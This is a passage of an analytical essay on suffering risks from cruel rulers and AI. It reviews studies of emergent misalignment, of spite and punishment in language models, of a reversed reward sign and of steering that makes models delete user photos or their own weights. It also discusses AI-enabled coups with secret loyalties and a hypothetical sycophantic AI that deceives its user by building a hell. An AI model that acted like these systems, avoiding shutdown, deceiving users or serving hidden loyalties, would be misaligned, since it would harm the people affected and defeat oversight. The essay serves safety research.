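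History also offers some support for optimism, since foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge from power. But Vietnam invaded Cambodia after years of Khmer Rouge attacks across the border, and the Allies were not fighting mainly to close the concentration camps. A fanatical state that tortured its own subjects but left its neighbours alone might have lasted much longer.

People living under the most totalitarian regimes have had little success against them. Althaus and his co-authors fear that advanced AI could give later rulers much better surveillance. They also fear that life extension, or a digital copy of the ruler's mind, could end the succession crises that used to follow a dictator's death.

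The total amount of suffering depends heavily on how long such a regime lasts. If it has a 1% chance of falling each year, it will last 100 years on average, which is one ten-millionth of the life of a civilization that survives for a billion years. To last a billion years on average, its chance of falling would have to be one in a billion each year. No government has been nearly that stable, so fanatical rule could last that long only if technology completely changed politics.

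The suffering under short-lived regimes could still add up if new ones kept appearing. Suppose that each year, a region without a cruel government has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting one, and a cruel government has a 1% chance of falling. In the long run, the region would be under cruel rule about 1% of the time. Preventing any single regime from becoming permanent would then leave much of the problem in place. A skeptic can answer that people in a rich and stable civilization might learn to prevent new cruel regimes. Althaus and his co-authors do think that fanaticism is more likely to die out than to conquer the world.

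They also warn against trying to remove all fanatics from power at any cost, because that aim would itself be absolutist and could start the wars everyone hopes to avoid.

### DiGiovanni's objections to the optimists

In 2021 DiGiovanni published a critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's view that human survival is likely to be good on balance. Several of his objections are relevant to how much a small amount of cruelty could matter.

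The suggestion that humanity might relieve more suffering than it deliberately created depends on a guess that the ratio of altruistic to anti-altruistic spending would be 40 to 1. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be 10 to 1 at most. At 10 to 1, the original formula puts 10% of the resources in question into new suffering and 4.5% into relieving old suffering, which reverses the conclusion. The two amounts are equal at 21 to 1. Because halving the original guess is enough to change the result, the estimate can't support much confidence in either direction.

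DiGiovanni lowers the ratio because he expects the agents who spread through space to be those who value life and want more of it, and he thinks their attempts to help could create enormous numbers of beings who suffer. This suffering would be incidental, so his objection does not depend on there being more sadists. It weakens the optimists' case for survival but not their claim that few people are cruel.

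Another of DiGiovanni's objections is more relevant to cruelty. Many people who think about the long-term future believe that a good world needs many things at once, such as freedom, friendship, knowledge and variety, and that a world with only some of them would be worth much less. A terrible world, however, may need only pain. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who suggests that a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure may be good but not very good, while a world containing only intense physical pain is very bad. If that is right, a cruel agent could do more harm than an altruist could do good with the same resources.

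This argument, too, works better for sadists than for punitive people. Someone who wants a traitor to feel guilty and understand why he is suffering needs the traitor's mind to be complex enough to do so, even if pain itself is simple. Anyone who thinks happiness is as simple as pain, and as valuable as pain is bad, can reject the argument altogether.

DiGiovanni defends moral views on which no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently extreme suffering, and discusses the idea that no number of mild pains can be as bad as one extreme agony. For someone who accepts this idea, *e* has no finite value if the incidental suffering is mild, and even a very small *p* could then make deliberate torture the greater concern. But incidental suffering can also be extreme, so the idea is a reason to care most about the worst suffering, whatever its cause. Animals burn to death in forest fires that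 nobody started, and a digital mind might be in agony without its owner's knowledge.

### Extreme outcomes and guesses

People who worry about deliberate cruelty sometimes appeal to the history of disasters. A few wars and massacres have caused most of the deaths from such events, so we might expect a few terrible outcomes to account for most future suffering too. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.

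Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who writes about reducing suffering, thinks this argument is much less obvious than it seems. In *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering reprinted in his *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2022), he argues that even if suffering has a fat-tailed distribution, one or a few sources need not account for most of it. Suppose there are twenty kinds of catastrophe, each with the same small chance of becoming equally enormous. Nearly all the expected suffering comes from extreme outcomes, but each kind of catastrophe contributes only 5% of it. One kind might be a hell created by a fanatic, and another might be digital workers whose pain nobody noticed.

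A skeptic can object to multiplying guesses at all, because when the possible harm is large enough, almost any chance will produce an alarming answer. DiGiovanni, for example, supposes a one-in-a-million chance that humans will spread or simulate wildlife on the scale of a million Earths. The expected amount is then as large as all the wildlife on one Earth, though nobody could say whether the chance is one in a million or one in a trillion.

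The formula for *R* has this problem severely. Suppose we are 90% sure that each of its five quantities is within a factor of ten of the starting value, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. We can then be 90% sure only that *R* lies between about 1/170 and 170. The average of *R* is about 130, which seems to show that deliberate suffering matters far more. But the average of 1/*R* is also about 130, which seems to show that incidental suffering matters far more. Both averages come from the same guesses, and both are large because those guesses are so uncertain.

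Any estimate of the expected suffering multiplies several quantities that nobody has measured. This is as good a reason to distrust the last step of the rarity argument, which calls the expected suffering negligible, as it is to distrust a confident warning. A skeptic can avoid the difficulty by having strong independent grounds for thinking that one of the quantities is practically zero. The rarity of cruel wishes doesn't provide such grounds, since even skeptics who think these wishes are rare usually accept that some people have them. The best candidate is the chance that cruel people would hold power for a very long time, but the evidence about that comes from a few centuries of politics on one planet.

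### Whether warnings could make it worse

Buhler includes the power of sadists among the main factors that determine how serious s-risks are. But he isn't sure anyone should try to reduce that power, because he worries that drawing attention to such an unlikely danger could make it more likely.

The more we agree with the skeptics that the risk is small, the stronger the case for his caution. Suppose a public campaign would cut the risk by a tenth but also add a 1 in 100,000 chance that somebody acts on an idea he got from it. If the original risk was 1%, the campaign prevents a hundred times as much risk as it adds, but if it was one in a million, the campaign adds a hundred times as much as it prevents. The two effects are equal when the original risk is 1 in 10,000. These figures are also invented, and Buhler says we don't know which ideas encourage sadism or what happens when people hear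 more about them. He suggests looking for historical evidence and running surveys or experiments.

He also doubts that reducing sadism would always reduce s-risks. Measures against sadism might have important side effects we haven't thought of. For instance, they might also make people less spiteful, and a reputation for spite can protect an otherwise decent agent from bullies.

*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, more confidently treats a lasting increase in sadism, especially among the most powerful agents, as a reliable risk factor worth reducing. Buhler could agree that such an increase would be bad and still doubt that a particular campaign would prevent it. Some precautions avoid his worry because they don't require anyone to describe a hell. People can defend courts and elections, or make coups harder to carry out, for reasons unrelated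 to sadism.

The harm an explicit warning could do depends on how familiar the idea already is. Billions of people have heard of hell, so one more essay about endless punishment will hardly change their view of it. Far fewer have considered that humans might build a hell, and some people may first encounter that possibility in a warning against it.

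## What AI systems and the people who direct them would want

Developers train AI systems on much of what people publish, which also includes warnings about man-made hells. These systems may one day have more power than any dictator has had. The danger depends on what the systems want if they escape human control, and on what the people directing them want if they don't.

### Goals that nobody chose

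The rarity argument looks strongest for an AI that nobody directs. A hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill everyone for their atoms, but keeping people in pain would not get it any more paperclips. The argument from the size of the space of possible values also works better for such an AI than for humans, because a goal picked at random from all possible goals would hardly ever involve how anyone feels. An AI with such a goal might still run vast numbers of minds that suffer while they work for it, but their suffering would be an incidental s-risk.

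However, developers don't pick goals at random. Today's leading systems start out as language models, which learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. That writing is full of people who love, envy, punish and torture each other, so a system trained on it has at least learned what guilt and revenge are. Its goals are much more likely than random ones to be about minds. Developers try to make those goals kind, but there are several ways the goals could turn out cruel.

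### Villains in the training text

A language model that has only learned to predict text can continue a story as a saint or a murderer. Developers then train it further, in a step called post-training, so that it answers as a helpful assistant. But what it has learned about how AIs behave may come partly from science fiction in which the AI turns on its makers.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training several fairly small language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then described situations to each model and had it choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents about badly behaved AIs, about 1% of the training text, raised it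 to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%.

The rates of 45% and 51% are weaker evidence of harm than they appear, because a model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. On separate questions that did not match the invented documents, the bad examples made no difference, while the good ones reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%. After post-training, the good examples still helped, and the model that had read extra stories about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

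This is mildly reassuring for Buhler, who worries that talking about sadism could spread it. One more essay about cruel machines probably has little effect on an AI, and developers can add good examples. But the experiment provides little evidence about cruelty, because Tice and colleagues designed the misaligned actions to be useful for many goals, as gaining resources or staying switched on would be. A ruthless AI would choose them whether or not it wanted anyone to suffer.

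### Contests that reward spite

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton are more concerned about training in which AIs compete with each other. Suppose two AIs play a game in which one can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. Doing so is a mistake if developers reward each AI for its own score, but a good move if they keep whichever AI scores higher, because the AI gains 2 points on its rival. After many such games, the surviving AI may want its rivals to lose as an end in itself, which is a form of spite.

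Spite can also be useful to an AI, because opponents may give in to its demands if they know it will fight even when it would lose more than it gains. An AI could pick up spite by imitation, too. Nearly half the students in the Czech experiment destroyed a partner's money in retaliation even though they gained nothing by it, and an AI trained to copy such people might learn to value retaliation for its own sake.

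Macé and colleagues give another example, which comes close to unlimited punitive values. In it, AIs learn to cooperate in training because each would punish a single betrayal forever. As long as the threat works, none of them betrays another, so the punishment never happens and training never corrects its harshness. An AI might then meet its first traitor after its developers have released it. They call this a toy example, but it shows how a readiness to punish endlessly could arise even if nobody involved is cruel.

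A spiteful AI would not necessarily want suffering, since it might be content to take everything its rival owns. Developers can avoid much of the problem by rewarding absolute scores, leaving out zero-sum games, and removing vengeful examples from the training data. Macé and colleagues are not confident that this would work on an AI whose goals had otherwise escaped its developers' control. If an AI's final goals grow out of motives it formed early in training, developers would have to predict how those motives turn into final goals. If early motives matter little, a less spiteful scoring rule could still help, but only if the AI adopted the goal it was scored on, rather than just acting as if it had, and kept that goal in new situations. Macé and colleagues also note that an AI known to be less spiteful might get worse deals from others, though they expect this effect to be small.

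Researchers have tried some of the economists' punishment games on language models. In one game in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and can give up 6 more to take 30 from the partner. The game then ends, so punishing the partner can't win anything back. The study found that models that reason at length before answering punish less than models that answer at once. *Outraged AI* (2025) describes a game where a bystander sees somebody divide 30 points unfairly, and can give up as many as 9 of its own 10 points to reduce that person's earnings to zero. When language models played the bystander, the emotions they reported affected their decisions more than the number of points they would lose did.

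Language models therefore show at least some of people's willingness to punish strangers for no gain. But points are worth nothing to a language model, and its training data probably includes many descriptions of similar experiments, so it may be predicting what a person would do.

A punitive agent also needs somebody to blame, so it matters how readily an AI attributes malice to others. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) gave several models a story about a physician who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment nobody received. When the physician reported the fraud, the models attributed less desire to harm the colleague to the physician than human readers did. In a similar story about an insurance employee, 8.5 to 16.3% of people mentioned such a desire when they explained the employee's behaviour in their own words,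 compared with at most 1% of one model's answers.

That model could have learned to hide its suspicions, so Wu and Shi trained simple programs to detect motives in its internal activity. They found no sign that it was concealing a belief that the physician was malicious. When they added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model mentioned malice in 55 to 93% of its answers, so it can recognise malice when a story supplies a motive. In both stories, though, the questions were about the person who may expose wrongdoing, and a punitive AI would be more interested in the people who committed it.

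### A goal with its sign reversed

An AI could also become cruel through a programming error. In many training methods, a program scores the AI's behaviour, and the AI learns to make that score as high as possible. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the score, the AI learns to do whatever its developers consider worst.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes how researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly when a change to the code reversed the score. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug affected another part of the formula, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished.

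The incident is a good reply to the argument that opposed values are extremely rare. The exact opposite of a goal may be almost impossible to reach by chance, but a single typing error can turn a goal into its opposite. A reversed goal is cruel only if the original goal was about welfare. Reversing the paperclip maker's goal would produce an AI that destroys paperclips. The danger lies in reversing the goal of an AI built to create as much happiness and as little suffering as possible.

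A reversed sign is also easy to notice. Anyone who read a page of the 2019 model's output could see that something was wrong. For such an error to cause astronomical suffering, developers would have to miss it until the AI was too powerful to switch off. That seems unlikely as long as they test their systems throughout training, but it would be more likely if AIs trained their successors with little human supervision.

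### Emergent misalignment

Striking evidence of malice in language models was found by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, a small amount of extra training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about a fifth of the model's answers were then misaligned. Some suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and others called for the end of humanity.

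Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, reported that when they asked the model which fictional AIs it admired, it named AM, from Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*. AM keeps the last few humans alive so that it can go on torturing them. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used the same flawed code but had the user request it for a computer security class, and the model behaved normally. It seems to have learned something from the apparent bad faith of whoever wrote the code.

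OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains the effect in terms of "personas", types of people whose behaviour a model learns from text. The underlying study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several patterns that correspond to misaligned personas. The pattern for a "toxic" persona influenced the bad answers most strongly. Fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

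Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such patterns in four models. When they strengthened a single pattern in a well-behaved model, as many as 62% of its answers became misaligned. They also searched a million web pages for text associated with the patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that language models learn malice from human writing, even though their developers never ask for it.

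Most studies report only how often a model's answers are misaligned, which doesn't tell us whether the model is cruel. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately in eight models, before and after fine-tuning on each of 13 sets of examples. The table shows the average change in three of their measures. A score of 0 means fine-tuning made no difference, and 1 would mean the model now behaved as badly as possible.

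| Model | All eight behaviours | Anti-human sentiment | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Anti-human sentiment increased in most models. It hardly increased when Domingues and colleagues used harmless versions of the same examples. The two newest models changed least, but for Qwen3.8 this may be because the training method did not reach most of its unusual internal structure, so it isn't safe to conclude that newer models are immune.

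None of the eight measures tracks a desire for others to suffer. Anti-human sentiment is the closest, but somebody who despises humans may just want to be rid of them. Other researchers have a language model rate how "evil" an answer is, but that doesn't isolate sadism either. The instructions for one such rating, printed in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), put manipulation, cruelty used as a tool, the destruction of humans and satisfaction at their pain on a single scale. An AI could therefore score high for sadism or for plain ruthlessness, much as the word "malevolent" covers both torturers and indifferent businessmen.

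### Values or role-play

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on flawed code and rated how evil their answers to 2,000 ordinary questions were. The answers were more evil the more closely a question resembled the fine-tuning examples, as measured by the original model's internal activity (the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.75). If fine-tuning had turned the models into villains, we would expect them to behave like villains whatever the subject. When they told the original models to act evil, there was no such pattern on average (−0.08), and the answers were more evil overall, with a mean score of 50 out of 100, compared with 28 for the fine-tuned models.

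Li and colleagues also doubt that all these models share one internal "direction" for misalignment. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found in that model cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on flawed code raised them to 15.3%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the effect varies from question to question, and that the original model's internal activity helps predict where it will appear.

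These results are evidence against a complete change of character, but a model could still have a toxic persona that becomes active only in some contexts. In either case, the malice does not seem to reflect very deep values, because it depends on how closely the conversation resembles a programming exercise, and fine-tuning on harmless examples can quickly remove it.

Another experiment produced destructive behaviour without any fine-tuning. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), models could delete a user's photos or do nothing, and normally they never deleted the photos. When researchers pushed a model's internal activity in a direction associated with pain, it deleted them 75% of the time, compared with 13% for a push in a random direction. When the choice was between deleting its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and turning on a lamp, the same push made it delete its weights 88% of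 the time. The push seems to have made the model destructive in general, since a wish to hurt the user would not explain why it deleted its own weights.

Role-play can still be dangerous. An AI that plays a torturer while it controls real prisons or real digital minds does the same things as one that wants to torture. The main difference is how long it would continue. The role-playing AI would stop when the role ended, whereas an AI with an intrinsic preference for suffering would try to keep its victims in pain and would resist attempts to change its goals. These experiments don't show that kind of persistence.

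A better test would copy the physician's offer to the ruler. Researchers could let a fine-tuned model end a character's pain without changing anything else, and see whether it refused. If it kept refusing in unrelated situations, and even when refusing meant giving up something it otherwise pursued, we would have much better reason to think it wanted the pain.

### A ruler who needs no helpers

An AI that reliably does what it is told would solve the problem of runaway AI, but its behaviour would depend on who gave the orders. Althaus and his co-authors remark that "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia".

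Past dictators needed soldiers, guards and clerks, any of whom could refuse, desert or warn the victims. If an order needs 100 people and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that they all obey is about 0.6%. If 100 copies of one AI do the same work, they will probably all refuse or all obey, so a ruler whose AI obeys is unlikely to be stopped by a few refusals.

We have less protection now than the example suggests. A dictator can replace people who refuse, and others obey because they have seen what happened to those who didn't. Leader Maynard's finding that most perpetrators of mass killing are psychologically ordinary suggests that willing helpers have been easy to find. But human helpers have rarely been entirely reliable, and they grow old, get tired and sometimes change sides.

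AI could also make it easier to take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a leader might replace officials and soldiers with AIs loyal to him alone, build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or keep the most capable AI for himself. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that AI might allow coups that depend on manipulation and involve little bloodshed. Such coups would attract more plotters, including people who would never start a civil war. They might also reduce the advantage fanatics have in violent struggles, because a plotter with obedient machines has less need of followers willing to die.

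MacAskill, who gave the best-known version of the rarity argument, is quite pessimistic about people who gain total power. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80,000 Hours, 2026), he calls leaders such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao psychopathic and sadistic, and points out that they were not a random selection of people. He also thinks someone with total power is less likely to reflect well on their values, because reflection often comes from dealing with other people. He can still believe few people want bad things because they are bad, but his description of these leaders casts doubt on the argument's second premise, that cruel people have no more power than others.

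### The hell its user believes in

Althaus and his co-authors also discuss a case in which an AI creates a hell without being ordered to. Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear, and some users have developed delusions as a result. A superintelligent AI might go further and change the world to fit its user's beliefs.

A believer might be certain that the saved go to paradise and the damned burn. His AI could tell him that it has found no such places, or it could build a paradise and let him think that God made it. If it built the paradise, he would expect to see the damned suffer, because his scriptures say that the saved can see them, and the AI would then build a hell to complete the deception. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* presents this as conceivable rather than likely, and notes that firm principles against deception would prevent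 it.

A skeptic can reply that an AI which only wants to please the believer doesn't need real victims. It could show him convincing images of burning people who feel nothing, like the judge's staged footage from prison. These would satisfy him equally well and would probably be easier to make. The AI would cause real suffering only if it wanted his beliefs to be true, or if it could not make convincing victims without making them conscious.

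Some people hope to avoid such outcomes by having an AI do what its user would want if he knew more and had thought longer. Althaus and his co-authors imagine the leader of a religious dictatorship who gets a superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of torturing and executing people. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. They ask whether an AI acting in his interests might spare him this and try to make the world match his faith instead. That would be a strange way to follow an instruction to find out what he would want if he knew more, but the example shows that the result depends on whether the AI's designers, whom he may choose himself, put his knowledge or his comfort first.

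### AI that refuses

MacAskill compares a completely obedient AI to a hammer, which can hit a nail or a person's head equally well. The opposite extreme is an AI with goals entirely its own. He prefers something in between and points out that current models already refuse some requests.

Several AI companies have published rules for how their models should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters, and says that illegitimate power grabs used to require many people's cooperation. OpenAI's Model Spec includes genocide and torture among the harms that its models should never help to cause. If models reliably followed these rules, they could replace some of the protection that soldiers and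 officials used to provide by refusing to take part.

But a company that publishes good rules may still fail to train a model that follows them. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, sometimes with a small number of examples, as Domingues and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads public ones can try this.

The rules also protect us better from a company's customers than from its owners, because the owners can rewrite them. As Althaus and his co-authors point out, aligning an AI with a fixed set of principles doesn't help if a fanatic chooses *Mein Kampf* as the source of those principles. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* recommends that companies publish their models' rules and let outsiders verify them as far as possible, so that nobody can disguise a special interest as a public benefit.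 This might expose a model's secret loyalty to the head of the company, but it would not stop a government that was willing to act openly.

Today's fanatical regimes are less of a concern, because the leading AI companies are mostly American and the states that fanatics clearly govern have very small economies. Fanatics who insist that their AI share their dogmas may also fall behind rivals whose AI looks for the truth. However, their AI might learn to repeat the official doctrine to them while reasoning without it, as engineers in such states have often done.

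Althaus and his co-authors consider the democracies' lead in AI fragile, because China is catching up, other states may steal the technology, and the United States may not remain a liberal democracy. MacAskill would prefer several democracies to build superintelligence together. Any one of them might become authoritarian, but probably not all of them would, and an AI whose rules they wrote together would be less likely to obey a single head of state. The lead therefore protects us fairly well from fanatics who now govern poor countries, but much less from an insider who takes control of a leading company or government.

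### Misuse compared with misalignment

Althaus and his co-authors conclude that the worst futures may come from fanatics who misuse intent-aligned AI rather than from misaligned AI. This claim is only about the worst outcomes, so it could be true even if misaligned AI is much more likely than such misuse.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI escapes human control, and that one in 10,000 such AIs would want suffering for its own sake. The chance of a runaway AI that wants suffering is then 1 in 50,000. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that AI lets one person or a small group take lasting control of the world, and a 2% chance that whoever does so wants suffering for its own sake. The chance of both is 1 in 1,000, or 50 times as high. The two dangers would be equally likely if one in 200 runaway AIs wanted suffering for its own sake.

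These numbers are all invented, but they show that the comparison depends mainly on how much rarer cruelty is among runaway AIs than among people who seize power. The experiments give some support to Althaus and his co-authors. Language models can sound malicious after fine-tuning, but their malice is unstable and mostly not about suffering, whereas humans have held punitive wishes for whole lifetimes and built institutions to carry them out. The main reason for doubt is that future AIs may be very different from those researchers can test today, especially if developers train them in contests with each other.

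The comparison also leaves out suffering that nobody wants for its own sake. A runaway AI could cause an s-risk by using suffering minds as tools, or by carrying out threats against other AIs. Someone who cares about all astronomical suffering could therefore agree with Althaus and his co-authors about cruelty and still worry more about misaligned AI.

The two dangers also partly overlap, because a cruel ruler might make a mistake when trying to give an AI his values. A small mistake in giving an AI kind values could lose most of what makes a good world good. Cruel values may be less sensitive to mistakes if DiGiovanni is right that a terrible world needs little more than pain. For example, an AI that misunderstood whom its ruler wanted to punish might punish far more people than he intended.

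Work on making AI follow instructions reduces the danger from runaway AI, but it could make AI more useful to a cruel ruler, who might otherwise hesitate to hand his police and army over to machines he did not trust. Training AI to refuse cruel orders from anyone would help with both dangers. But it would also mean that even a legitimate government could not always make its AI obey, and that a few companies would decide which orders count as cruel.
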